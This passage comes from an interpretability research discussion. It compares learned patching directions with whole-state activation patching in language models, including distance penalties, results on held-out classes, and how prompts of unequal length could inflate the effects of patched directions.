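The natural state is an average over real inputs that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. In a Llama-based model, a small ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the distance alone reduced the gap between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

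These gains on new classes come from a small classifier, and the method penalizes harmless departures as much as harmful ones, which Grant and colleagues say they cannot reliably tell apart. Neither team tested whether the added term stops learned directions from moving the answer more than whole-state patching does. The term might do so, because it pulls the patched state toward a class average, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments the difference between class averages had about the same effect as the whole state.

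### What longer prompts might change

Grant and colleagues did not test prompts of unequal length, and Tanyel and Ayvaz did so only incidentally. In the grammar benchmark, the patched token was at different positions in 4% to 28% of the number-agreement pairs, in 62% to 66% of the gender-agreement pairs and in every pair of eight other tasks. But these are short sentences built from templates, and Tanyel and Ayvaz did not vary length on its own. They also excluded 2,065 sites where one sentence had no words in the relevant part. Adding a misleading remark before the question in only one prompt creates the same situation.

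Their formula suggests that such a remark could increase the excess. Suppose the average change of the state has a component of length 1 along the direction that the output depends on and a component of length 3 at right angles to it. The best direction can then reach ½ (1 + √10) = 2.08 times the whole-state effect. If the remark doesn't change the first component but raises the second to 6, the maximum becomes ½ (1 + √37) = 3.54.

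Only differences that all pairs share should matter in this way, since others largely cancel in the average. This may be why changing the noun in the agreement task had so little effect. The presence of a remark is a shared difference, so it wouldn't cancel.

The suggested test for MLP directions, which compares source runs with and without a neutral remark, would be easiest to interpret at the readout. Whole-state patching has a recovery of exactly 1 there regardless of prompt length, so any recovery above 1 is easy to measure. Whole-state patching is a less certain reference in earlier layers, because the copied state may itself carry traces of the shorter prompt.
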